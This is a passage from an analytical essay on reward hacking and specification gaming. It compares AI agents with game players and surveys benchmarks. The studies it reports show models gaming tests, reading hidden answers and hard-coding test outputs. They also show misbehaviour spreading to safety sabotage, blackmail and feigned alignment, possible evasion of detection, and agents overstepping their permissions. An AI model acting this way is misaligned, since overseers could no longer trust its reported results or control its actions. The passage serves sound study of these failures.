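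Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least. Adding a fallback option for impossible tasks sharply lowered the rate for models from OpenAI and xAI but not for the others. Explicitly banning the exploit reduced gaming in nearly all the models but did not eliminate it. The researchers concede that some settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but note that in most settings at least one model rarely took the exploit, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour.

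### How training changes the disposition

Training is the obvious possible explanation for such large differences between models on identical tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had used reinforcement learning to improve the first model's reasoning, producing the second. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense if the training consisted largely of mathematics and programming.

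Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to exploit them. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All models exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to exploit rewards can change a model's behavior well beyond tests. They trained models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' goals, although the tasks had not taught them to do any of this.

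The researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the spread to an association between cheating and bad intentions that the model learned from ordinary text. On their account, a model that learns to cheat without permission also learns to act like the sort of character who cheats, and giving permission breaks the association.

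Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by making the program quit before the tests ran or writing in the expected answers. They then gave it chances to misbehave in other settings, for instance by blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for a breach of financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat did worse on these later tests, unless they had learned to cheat with permission, in which case they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

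In another replication, however, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. So more than one laboratory has found evidence that misbehaviour spreads, but whether permission helps may depend on the model or the details of training.

### A gap further upstream

Someone who blames specifications can reasonably reply that a training reward is a specification too. In Jose and Stastny's training tasks, a program that quit before the tests earned the reward for passing them, and the model learned to write such programs. On this account, a disposition failure in a released agent can result from a specification gap in its training.

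The reply could become another way of blaming the specification for everything, since every model has had some training. To avoid that, its supporters have to identify a particular gap and show that closing it changes what the model does later. Jose and Stastny did this by training models on the same problems with the loopholes patched, and the broader misbehaviour did not increase.

There is some evidence of the same thing in a commercial model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote programs to fit particular tests at least partly because its training had rewarded this. They could not check the other leading models because they had no access to the training data, so they don't know how much of the behaviour in their settings came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training encourages.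 Only rewarded exploits would be an upstream gap in the same sense.

The effect of permission complicates the reply. Models trained with and without it were rewarded for the same exploits and learned them, yet they behaved differently afterwards. Nothing in the training tasks rewarded blackmail. The model generalised from exploiting faulty tests to blackmail, which a list of what the reward permitted would not have predicted. Counting the permission as part of the training specification, and saying that it closed the gap by allowing what the reward already encouraged, fits the definition but leaves out this generalisation, which is the most important step.

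The two diagnoses also matter to different people. A developer can patch the training tasks, but the firm that owns the full disk can't, so it has to treat the agent's disposition as a fact about the product it bought.

### Measuring a disposition before release

Advocates of testing reply that a disposition can be measured. Researchers can build a situation in which the rewarded route differs from the wanted one, run the agent many times and count how often it takes the rewarded route. This needn't cost much. Ozer and Nti paid $14.23 for their first 600 runs. A developer who finds a high rate can retrain the model, restrict its tools or decide not to release it.

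But the tests have to make the agent act. In another part of their work, Ozer and Nti described 200 dilemmas to each model and asked which option it would choose. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, but it took one in 86% of the programming runs. Jose and Stastny also found a mismatch between what a model said and what it did. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model expressed this belief in interviews and defended it in debate, so the belief should have protected it the way permission does. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents.

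A measured rate also depends on both the model and the situation. GPT-5's rates of 76% and 2.9% come from the same benchmark. The relevant situation can be narrow. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

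Dubiński and colleagues had similar results with models that had learned to write insecure programs. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour brought the rate of harmful answers to zero on the standard questions, but they returned when a prompt asked for the reply in a programming format. Dubiński and colleagues think a tester who doesn't know what was in the training data is unlikely to guess such cues. Their experiments are small and artificial, but in the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled conversation and left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

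Low rates of detected misbehaviour may become a reason for worry. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared such open misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR would want to know whether it had stopped misbehaving or had learned to evade detection. METR says that an ordinary test before release cannot settle this.

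### Knowing beforehand or explaining afterwards

The third view depends on showing that agents knew they were cheating. Asking them afterwards is the easiest method, but it works badly. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

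Confessions are no more reliable than denials, because a question can suggest its own answer. Ozer and Nti measured how steeply models discounted the future by asking them to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation but 12.6-fold when the model had already answered once, apparently because the model took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. Asking "Did you follow the user's intentions?" could similarly lead an agent that has just finished a task to confess. One check would be to ask the same question after honest runs. If the agent confesses about as often after those, its confessions are weak evidence that it departed from the user's intentions.

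*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that exploits in its games are deliberate, partly because a model that uses one almost always uses it again. Repetition makes accident unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model thought the exploit was unwanted. Similarly, a player who places a second mine on a wall to climb it may not think she is cheating.

Notes written before the act are better evidence, when they exist. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating beforehand, although some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and that models often seemed to present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale could be self-justification or an honest mistake.

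*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores two judgements in a model's reasoning that would together make a strong case for this view: whether the solution does what the task intended, and whether the evaluator will accept it. A model may predict that its program will pass because it judges the program correct. But if it writes before submitting that the program is wrong and will pass the tests anyway, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation.

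For agents that leave no notes, investigators could give the same situation to many fresh copies, asking some to judge the proposed action and others to carry out the task. Suppose 95% of the judging copies reject deleting the customer records, while 40% of the acting copies delete them. If each copy's answer and action are fixed in advance, at least 35% of the copies would delete the records when acting but reject the deletion when judging. The model would clearly have the information it needed, but it would still be uncertain whether any one copy had used that information when it deleted the records.

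## Human players and AI agents compared in the same games

The comparison with players also depends on whether an agent understands what people want. Most people who start a racing game know that they are supposed to race. Players surprise designers partly because they look for the best way to win. If agents do the same, designers' experience with players is useful evidence about agents. It is weaker evidence if agents cause surprises only because they don't know what a game is for.

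### Racing and circling

*CoastRunners* is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to maximise its score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, returning to each one just as it reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, without having to finish the race.

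The agent was collecting points while the people were presumably racing, so the 20% doesn't measure who was better at the game. It would be fairer to compare the agent with people told to ignore the race and maximise their score. Some of them would probably find the lagoon, given what *Civilization* players did with their forests. But OpenAI expected the vast majority of people to try to complete the course. If that is right, a designer could have watched people play for years without learning that the lagoon was a problem.

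### NetHack teams that avoided the dungeon

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player must descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. In 2021, a competition invited people to build programs that could win the game. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

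Many high-scoring entries stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues say that the agents learned to do this and did not know it was undesirable. But *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) indicates that people made some of these choices. Entrants could write their programs by hand instead of training them, and hand-written programs took the top three places.

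The starting character rotated under the rules, and weak characters such as the Tourist lowered an entry's median score. Some entries therefore stayed on the top levels to avoid dangerous monsters, which probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. Some also quit a game once they reached a certain score. The winning entry's median was 5,300 points, while people who win the game average 6.98 million.

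The competition told entrants that the aim was to win *NetHack*, but Hambro and colleagues write that many teams raised their scores at the expense of progress through the dungeon. So people who understand the aim of a game may still pursue the score that decides the prize. People can also play without pursuing a high score, as some expert players do when they try to win *NetHack* with as low a score as possible.

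### What the hide-and-seek researchers expected

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's researchers expected the agents in their hide-and-seek game to hide, chase and build forts, but did not expect them to surf on boxes.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the hiders one point at each step when all of them were out of sight and took one away when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents got no reward for using boxes or ramps, yet the hiders began building forts after about 25 million games, and the seekers began using ramps about 75 million games later. After another 10 million, the hiders had learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

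The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and surf on them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

Box surfing worked because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Somebody could have worked this out from the rules for moving and grabbing, as with the mines in *Deus Ex*. In both cases, the designers overlooked how rules they had written could combine.

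Dharna and colleagues think human players still differ from AI agents, because common sense or physical intuition often leads people to respect limits that nobody has built into a game. That may be true of most players, but speedrunners are an exception.

### People who play like optimisers

Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Like the *CoastRunners* agent, they optimise one measure and will use flaws in the game to do it. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) write in *SpeedrunBench* that speedrunners discover strategies designers never anticipated and come to understand a game's mechanics more completely than its developers. A speedrunner found a new glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* 40 years after its release. Some studios have consulted speedrunners while designing new games.

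Erdil and Sevilla (2023) explain in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* that each speedrunning community agrees on constraints, and that different constraints define different categories of the same game. Runs that use glitches can therefore have their own leaderboard, separate from ordinary runs. The *CoastRunners* agent had only one measure of success, and nobody had decided whether circling was allowed.

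The example of speedrunners suggests that a person who cares about a single measure will surprise designers in much the same way as a trained agent. But speedrunners are a small and unusual group, and most designers' experience is with players who want several things from a game at once.

### Where language-model agents fit

People usually play *Pokémon* to collect badges and become champion. The developer Peter Whidden trained an agent on *Pokémon Red* with a reward for seeing new screens, hoping this would make it explore. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the picture, so it could earn rewards without travelling. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger change in the picture before a screen counted as new.

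In 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly the same game. It became champion after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model. Zhang changed the software around the model whenever it ran into difficulties, so the result isn't purely the model's own, but the model pursued the same goal a person would. It also made a very human mistake when it looked for tea where the game required soda, apparently because it had confused two versions of *Pokémon*.

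Newer models play faster but are still slower than the best people. Fujinuma and colleagues tested models from mid-2026 on nine games. In *Pokémon*, the human record for reaching the first badge is about 11 minutes. Claude Opus 5 took about 45 minutes and Grok 4.6 took more than two hours.

The researchers also let agents write out a whole run in advance as a list of button presses, see how it went, and edit it over 200 turns. In *SuperTux*, a free game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, they gave seven models a slow run of 9,498 frames to improve. None shortened it by more than 12%. When six of the models had to find a route from scratch, five produced runs about four to five times faster than their edited versions of the slow run.

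Giving the agents more chances to test ideas had a similar effect. When Fujinuma and colleagues allowed up to 200 candidate runs per turn, DeepSeek V4 Pro cut the slow run to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. Without those trials, it had reached only 9,428 frames.

So, like ordinary players, these agents tend to interpret a game's goal in the usual way and stay close to a route that already works. When they can make many quick, scored attempts, they become more like speedrunners or the older agents. A developer who wants an agent to act predictably might therefore give it an example route and few chances to experiment. The evidence for this is limited, because the benchmark measures a route's speed, not whether a designer would have foreseen it.

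### The case against the comparison

A critic could accept all these parallels and still think the comparison misleading, because designers' complaints about unpredictable players have little to do with an agent that has access to a company's server. Game designers often welcome surprises. They control all the rules of a closed world, and the damage from a bad strategy stays inside it. Their players know what a game is for and approach a problem in many different ways, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same choice.

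Experts have also welcomed surprises from AI. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot, which good players rarely did at the time. Its developer, Noam Brown, says such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Dharna and colleagues also quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game *Diplomacy*, on the program Diplodocus. Playing England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, later recovered and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas but still avoids its riskiest opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game. In poker and *Diplomacy*, the rules define winning correctly, so a surprising way to win is usually welcome. How hard a surprise was to predict also doesn't depend on whether people welcome it.

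If game designers can't foresee what happens in a small world whose every rule they control, developers whose agents use other people's software will probably find it harder. Even a narrow task has other software around it. The *StarCraft* agents left the area their researchers controlled, and FunSearch, a system that writes programs to solve mathematical problems, once found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match. The critic is right that a studio can repair its whole world with a patch, while an AI developer can't repair someone else's website.

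The critic is right that harm in a game stays inside the game. The tokamak controller put mechanical strain on a real machine, which no game character can do. Designers' experience may help estimate how often surprises happen, but not how much harm they will do.

Some evidence suggests that agents are less varied than people. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all the agents used the same learned policy, and three separate training runs went through the same six stages. All six stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own policy. Across the 20 ordinary training runs in *NHL 26*, agents found only two kinds of shot.

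Suppose a strategy has a 1% chance of occurring to any one player. Among 1,000 players who think independently, about ten will find it. If 1,000 copies of a model always make the same choice, there is a 99% chance that none of them uses the strategy and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the studio will see a few surprises regularly, while the AI developer will usually see none and occasionally see a thousand at once. Identical agents are easier to test because testing one copy tests them all, but if the test misses a flaw, every copy has it. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases, because chance and different instructions vary what they do. In *Dogwood*, the same model won by conquest or by diplomacy depending on what the testers asked for.

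The most important difference in *CoastRunners* is that human players know the point of the game. Giving an agent human knowledge doesn't necessarily remove this difference, though for a while it seemed likely to. In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent on a huge number of videos of people playing *Minecraft* and then rewarded it for obtaining certain items. A glitch in the game's recipe book makes an item appear in the inventory without the player having crafted it. The item is useless, but it counted toward the reward, so the agent learned to collect these items.

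In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of progress in *NetHack* to help train an agent to find a character called the Oracle. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould on the first level, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then kept changing their appearance, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the scoring program recorded a success. Dharna and colleagues note that earlier methods had never found this trick, so the language model's knowledge may have helped the agent find it.

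Neither agent could read an explanation of what the researchers wanted. Current language models can, which makes them much more like human players. But understanding the aim doesn't guarantee acting on it. The *NetHack* teams understood the aim and still pursued a higher score, and some language models try to pass faulty tests even when they understand the purpose of the task.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

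A stronger agent's moves can be harder to predict even though the outcome is easier to predict. Someone who could predict every move of a great chess player could play just as well by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. The weaker player can still be fairly sure that the great player will win.

A bigger gap in ability makes the result of a game more certain and usually makes the stronger player's moves harder to guess. If a weaker player can narrow each of those moves down to three equally likely options, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is (1/3)⁴⁰, or about one in 12 quintillion. But in the standard rating system, a player rated 800 points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99% of the available points.

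Libratus's professional poker opponents received a daily record of every hand it had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden, but they still lost. When AlphaGo played Move 37, some experts thought the operator had made a mistake, and the developers' colleagues in London were unsure for an hour or two how the game would go.

Speedrunning records suggest that progress can be predictable even when methods aren't. Erdil and Sevilla studied 1,731 records in 25 categories and found that improvements shrink in a regular way. In their fitted model, each doubling of the number of records cuts the typical percentage improvement by about 60%, so if the tenth improvement takes 1% off the record, the twentieth will take off about 0.4%. Their forecasts of records eight weeks ahead had an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change. The model contains no information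 about how any game works, so it can forecast a faster time but not the method used to achieve it. It is poor at forecasting the few very large improvements, which may be the ones where a player finds a new exploit.

Greater ability doesn't always make moves harder to predict. If there is only one good option and the observer can find it, a stronger player will choose it more reliably. Johnson calculated that tiny cities were the best strategy in *Civilization*, so a designer who had made the same calculation could have expected good players to build them.

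Success is also hard to predict when an agent isn't clearly strong enough for the task. Fujinuma and colleagues ran ten models on both *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon*, a similar but much less famous game. The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This may be partly because no model improved the starting *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, so the models differed too little to rank meaningfully.

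A correct prediction that an agent will succeed is useful only if the developer knows what it will succeed at. OpenAI could reasonably have predicted that its *CoastRunners* agent would score highly, but it wrongly assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The developers could have discovered this mistake by asking whether a boat could score highly without finishing, even if they hadn't predicted that the agent would circle in a lagoon. A rough calculation of the points a boat could earn by returning to the same targets might have been enough.

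That question is harder to ask about a language-model agent, because the developer may not know which measure the agent will pursue. The models Ozer and Nti tested differed in whether they followed the written task or the faulty test. Even someone who expected every model to succeed would have needed to know which of the two it would try to satisfy.

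## Whether more freedom produces more specification gaps

If agents are like players in an open world, an agent with more freedom should expose more specification gaps, because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of actions it can take. But "more freedom" can mean more available actions (through extra tools or files, for example), longer tasks, vaguer instructions, or less human supervision.

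Giving an agent more available actions is the closest match to adding mechanics to a game. Vaguer instructions create gaps almost by definition, because they leave more unsaid. Less supervision removes someone who might have stopped the agent from using a gap, but it doesn't create one.

Most experiments measure how often agents use specification gaps, not how many gaps exist. If a developer adds tools and changes nothing else, every strategy the agent had before is still available, so the number of gaps can't fall. But the agent may use them less often, because a new tool can give it a way to complete the task as intended.

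### Planted exploits in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses text versions of games such as *Wordle*, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The researchers gave each model a simulated file system alongside the game and planted exploits in it. Software recorded when a model used one.

| Planted exploit | What counted as using it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
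| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a flaw in the game's code, which the model can read | 34.8% |
| Readable opponent prompt | Reading the other player's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Editable opponent prompt | Adding text to what the other player sees | 3.8% |

In *Wordle*, for example, a bug made the game accept guesses that were too short and fill in the missing letters from the secret word. Twelve models played each game in five runs of three rounds, and a run counted as exploitative if the model used an exploit in any round. The average rate of exploitative runs was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one exploit did not reliably predict its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but edited them in only 5.7%.

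The standard prompts mentioned the file system but did not specify which files the model could read. The researchers kept this ambiguity because real instructions have it too, and they concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity. In a separate test with five models, the rate fell for every model when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rules, and fell further, though not to zero, when the prompt forbade hacks and unintended behaviour.

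The same five models generally used the exploits more as the games got harder, although the file system stayed the same. In *Wordle*, the hardest level allowed two guesses instead of six, which gave the models less freedom within the game, but they cheated more.

Making the exploit harder to find reduced its use. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt told the model where the solution was. At the hardest, the solution was in an encrypted file among many decoy folders. Two models used the solution in every run at the easiest level and never at the others. The levels differed in more than the size of the file system, but the result suggests that a bigger environment leads to more exploitation only if it contains more exploits the agent can find.

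Three models also played ten rounds of *Wordle* in a row while remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several rounds to find the solution file, and then kept using it. Longer tasks can therefore make an agent more likely to find an exploit by giving it more chances. If a model had a constant 10% chance of finding an exploit in each round, it would have a 65% chance of finding it within ten rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

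All these figures measure the use of openings that the researchers already knew about. They don't show how often an agent discovers an unknown one, as players did with the mines in *Deus Ex*. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three leading models looked for ways to cheat on 1,860 existing command-line tasks without seeing the scoring code. They found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. Gaps that nobody planted are common, but the models had been told to look for them, and the audit didn't compare narrow tasks with open ones.

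### Longer coding projects

A long coding project involves many decisions that nobody reviews, so it resembles an open world more than *Wordle* does. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 projects, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

Each project had a written specification, visible tests that checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combined those features. In the database project, for example, separate visible tests checked whether the program could join tables, group results and filter groups, while a hidden test could require all three in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference program passed both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and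 call the difference the reward hacking gap.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the project. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, even though they did about as well on the visible tests.

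Few of these gaps came from deliberate cheating. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

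More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't think the agents did this deliberately, and it may only show that large programs are hard to build.

Sparse testing could also explain part of the effect of size. The short projects averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, while the long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, about a ninth as many tests per line. But adding visible tests of combined features had mixed results, cutting the database gap from 35 points to 9 and widening the compiler gap by 25 points.

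### Ten kinds of opportunity to cheat

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, including mathematical research, creative writing, protein design and board games. Most of the tasks imply that the agent should do its own work but contain a clue that leads to a shortcut. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the reference coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue.

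Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Rates also varied a lot between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work run but in only 2% of board games. GPT-6 Sol had an overall rate of 72% but never cheated in software engineering.

Part of the difference between agents comes from the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and passes their results back to it. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own harness with a general one, the rate for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Harnesses differ in many ways, so this doesn't show whether the available tools caused the increase.

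The researchers also added one of two short reminders to the prompt. The figures are average scores across the ten kinds of task.

| Agent | Original prompt | Told "Don't cheat!" | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The tools were the same in every column. Adding two words to the instructions removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, which suggests the original instructions had left a gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated most of the time with the added words, so its disposition explains its cheating better than a gap does.

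Some of these tasks are impossible to pass honestly. For instance, the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the true number of pieces and accepts an unrelated planted number. The rates may be higher than in ordinary work as a result. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues and acted less often on those they found. An agent that explores better finds more of what an environment contains, so the same environment can be more open for one agent than for another with the same permissions.

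### Varying one thing at a time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most direct test of how available actions affect specification gaps in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning to control some of the cars in a traffic simulator, with a deliberately faulty reward. They kept the reward and model size fixed and varied how finely the program could adjust a car's acceleration. With finer control, the program scored about the same on the faulty reward but lower on the true reward. This supports the game analogy, although finer control of one action is not the same as a new tool, and these programs learned from the faulty reward itself.

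*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older language models on the same banking requests, under the same rules, with and without tools for making transfers. The models broke the transfer rules in up to 85% of cases when they had the tools. Part of the difference between the two conditions was guaranteed, because a model without the tools could not make a forbidden transfer. The experiment shows that a model may refuse a request in text but carry it out when it has a tool. It does not show whether 20 tools are riskier than ten.

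In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data and programming tasks. Restricting which files agents could read lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%. But the restriction removed files that revealed answers, so it eliminated specific ways to cheat as well as reducing the agents' options. Adding three other protections lowered the rate to 0.8% with almost no drop in task success.

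Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the interface or the available exploits. An honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, and the average across models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Difficulty may also make agents choose more powerful tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), six of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time, and failures of the weaker tools made this more common.

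The evidence on length is less clear. Thaman tested chains of up to seven steps and found that exploits rose sharply at the fifth. That step was also the first that agents couldn't check for themselves, so length may not have been the cause. The repeated *Wordle* rounds avoid this problem, but the models carried what they had learned from one round to the next.

Researchers have isolated the effect of vague instructions better than that of any other kind of freedom. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks in running software systems, keeping the environment, tools and correct action the same. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Unclear targets, such as "the old one", most increased how often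 they acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would have wide effects did little to restrain them.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%.

Their results on supervision are harder to interpret. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with a harness that asks before continuing and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with three more permissive ones, but the harnesses also differ in other ways. Human approval is also an imperfect safeguard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people whose agent asked for approval accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions it showed them.

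Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under what they describe as continuous human supervision. The compiler's gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for autonomous agents that used one of the search methods. But the compiler had an advantage the autonomous agents lacked, because its development relied on a public test suite that also supplied 150 of the 299 hidden tests.

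### Openness, difficulty or the model

These results vary more with the model and task difficulty than with openness. Models range from 11% to 78% on the same tasks, though part of that range comes from their harnesses. Harder tasks raise the rate even when the tools and exploits stay the same. Vaguer instructions also have a clear effect, but they change the specification itself, so they can't show that a fixed specification fails more often in a more open environment.

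None of these studies varies only the number of ordinary tools a language-model agent has. None separates the effect of length from the effects of difficulty, memory and the ability to check one's work. The game analogy may still be right about the number of gaps, because most of the studies measure only how often agents use gaps that researchers planted or already knew about.

### An experiment on available actions

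A better test would give the same agents the same tasks with different numbers of tools. Adding a tool changes the specification slightly, because limits built into the environment are part of it, but researchers could still keep the instructions, rules and scoring the same. The rules would let the agent use any tool available.

Suppose researchers prepare 100 tasks that an agent can finish honestly with five basic tools. They then offer 5, 10, 20 or 40 tools. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, and the researchers draw the extra tools at random from ordinary software, such as a calendar, a database client and a task scheduler. They plant no exploits, and nobody approves the agent's steps in any group.

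A longer list of tools might confuse an agent even if it added no new abilities. One control group would therefore have 40 tools, 35 of them copies of the basic five under other names. The researchers would also compare how many steps honest runs took in each group, because the new tools might make the work easier or harder.

Reviewers who didn't know how many tools the agent had would inspect the result and the rest of the system. They would record a specification gap whenever the rules and scoring passed something that the task's author rejected. They would then calculate the share of runs with a gap and count the number of different gaps.

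Going from 10 tools to 20 should roughly double the number of different gaps if most gaps come from single tools, and roughly quadruple it if most come from pairs of tools, because the number of pairs rises from 45 to 190. The agents won't find every gap, so the researchers would also need to estimate how many the agents missed, as ecologists do for species they haven't observed.

The researchers would need about 435 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of runs with a gap. In practice they would need more, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. Repeating the experiment with several models and with harder versions of the tasks would show whether extra tools matter as much as difficulty or the choice of model.

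The researchers should separately analyse tools that let an agent stop and ask a person for help. GPT-5 cheated far less on some of the impossible programming tasks when it had that option, so the effect of extra freedom may depend more on what the new tools do than on how many there are.

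## What caused the failures of highly autonomous agents on record

The causes of a failure are harder to separate outside controlled experiments because nobody holds the tools, instructions and difficulty constant. Investigators have to work from what the agent's instructions covered, what anyone had tried beforehand, and what the agent wrote as it worked. The fullest records come from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

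On 26 August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack software through a known vulnerability. Each agent had a target program and one vulnerability it was supposed to use. To prove success, it had to submit a hidden piece of data called a flag. It had a command line and could install software from an internal package store, but OpenAI meant it to work without contact with other agents or open access to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability.

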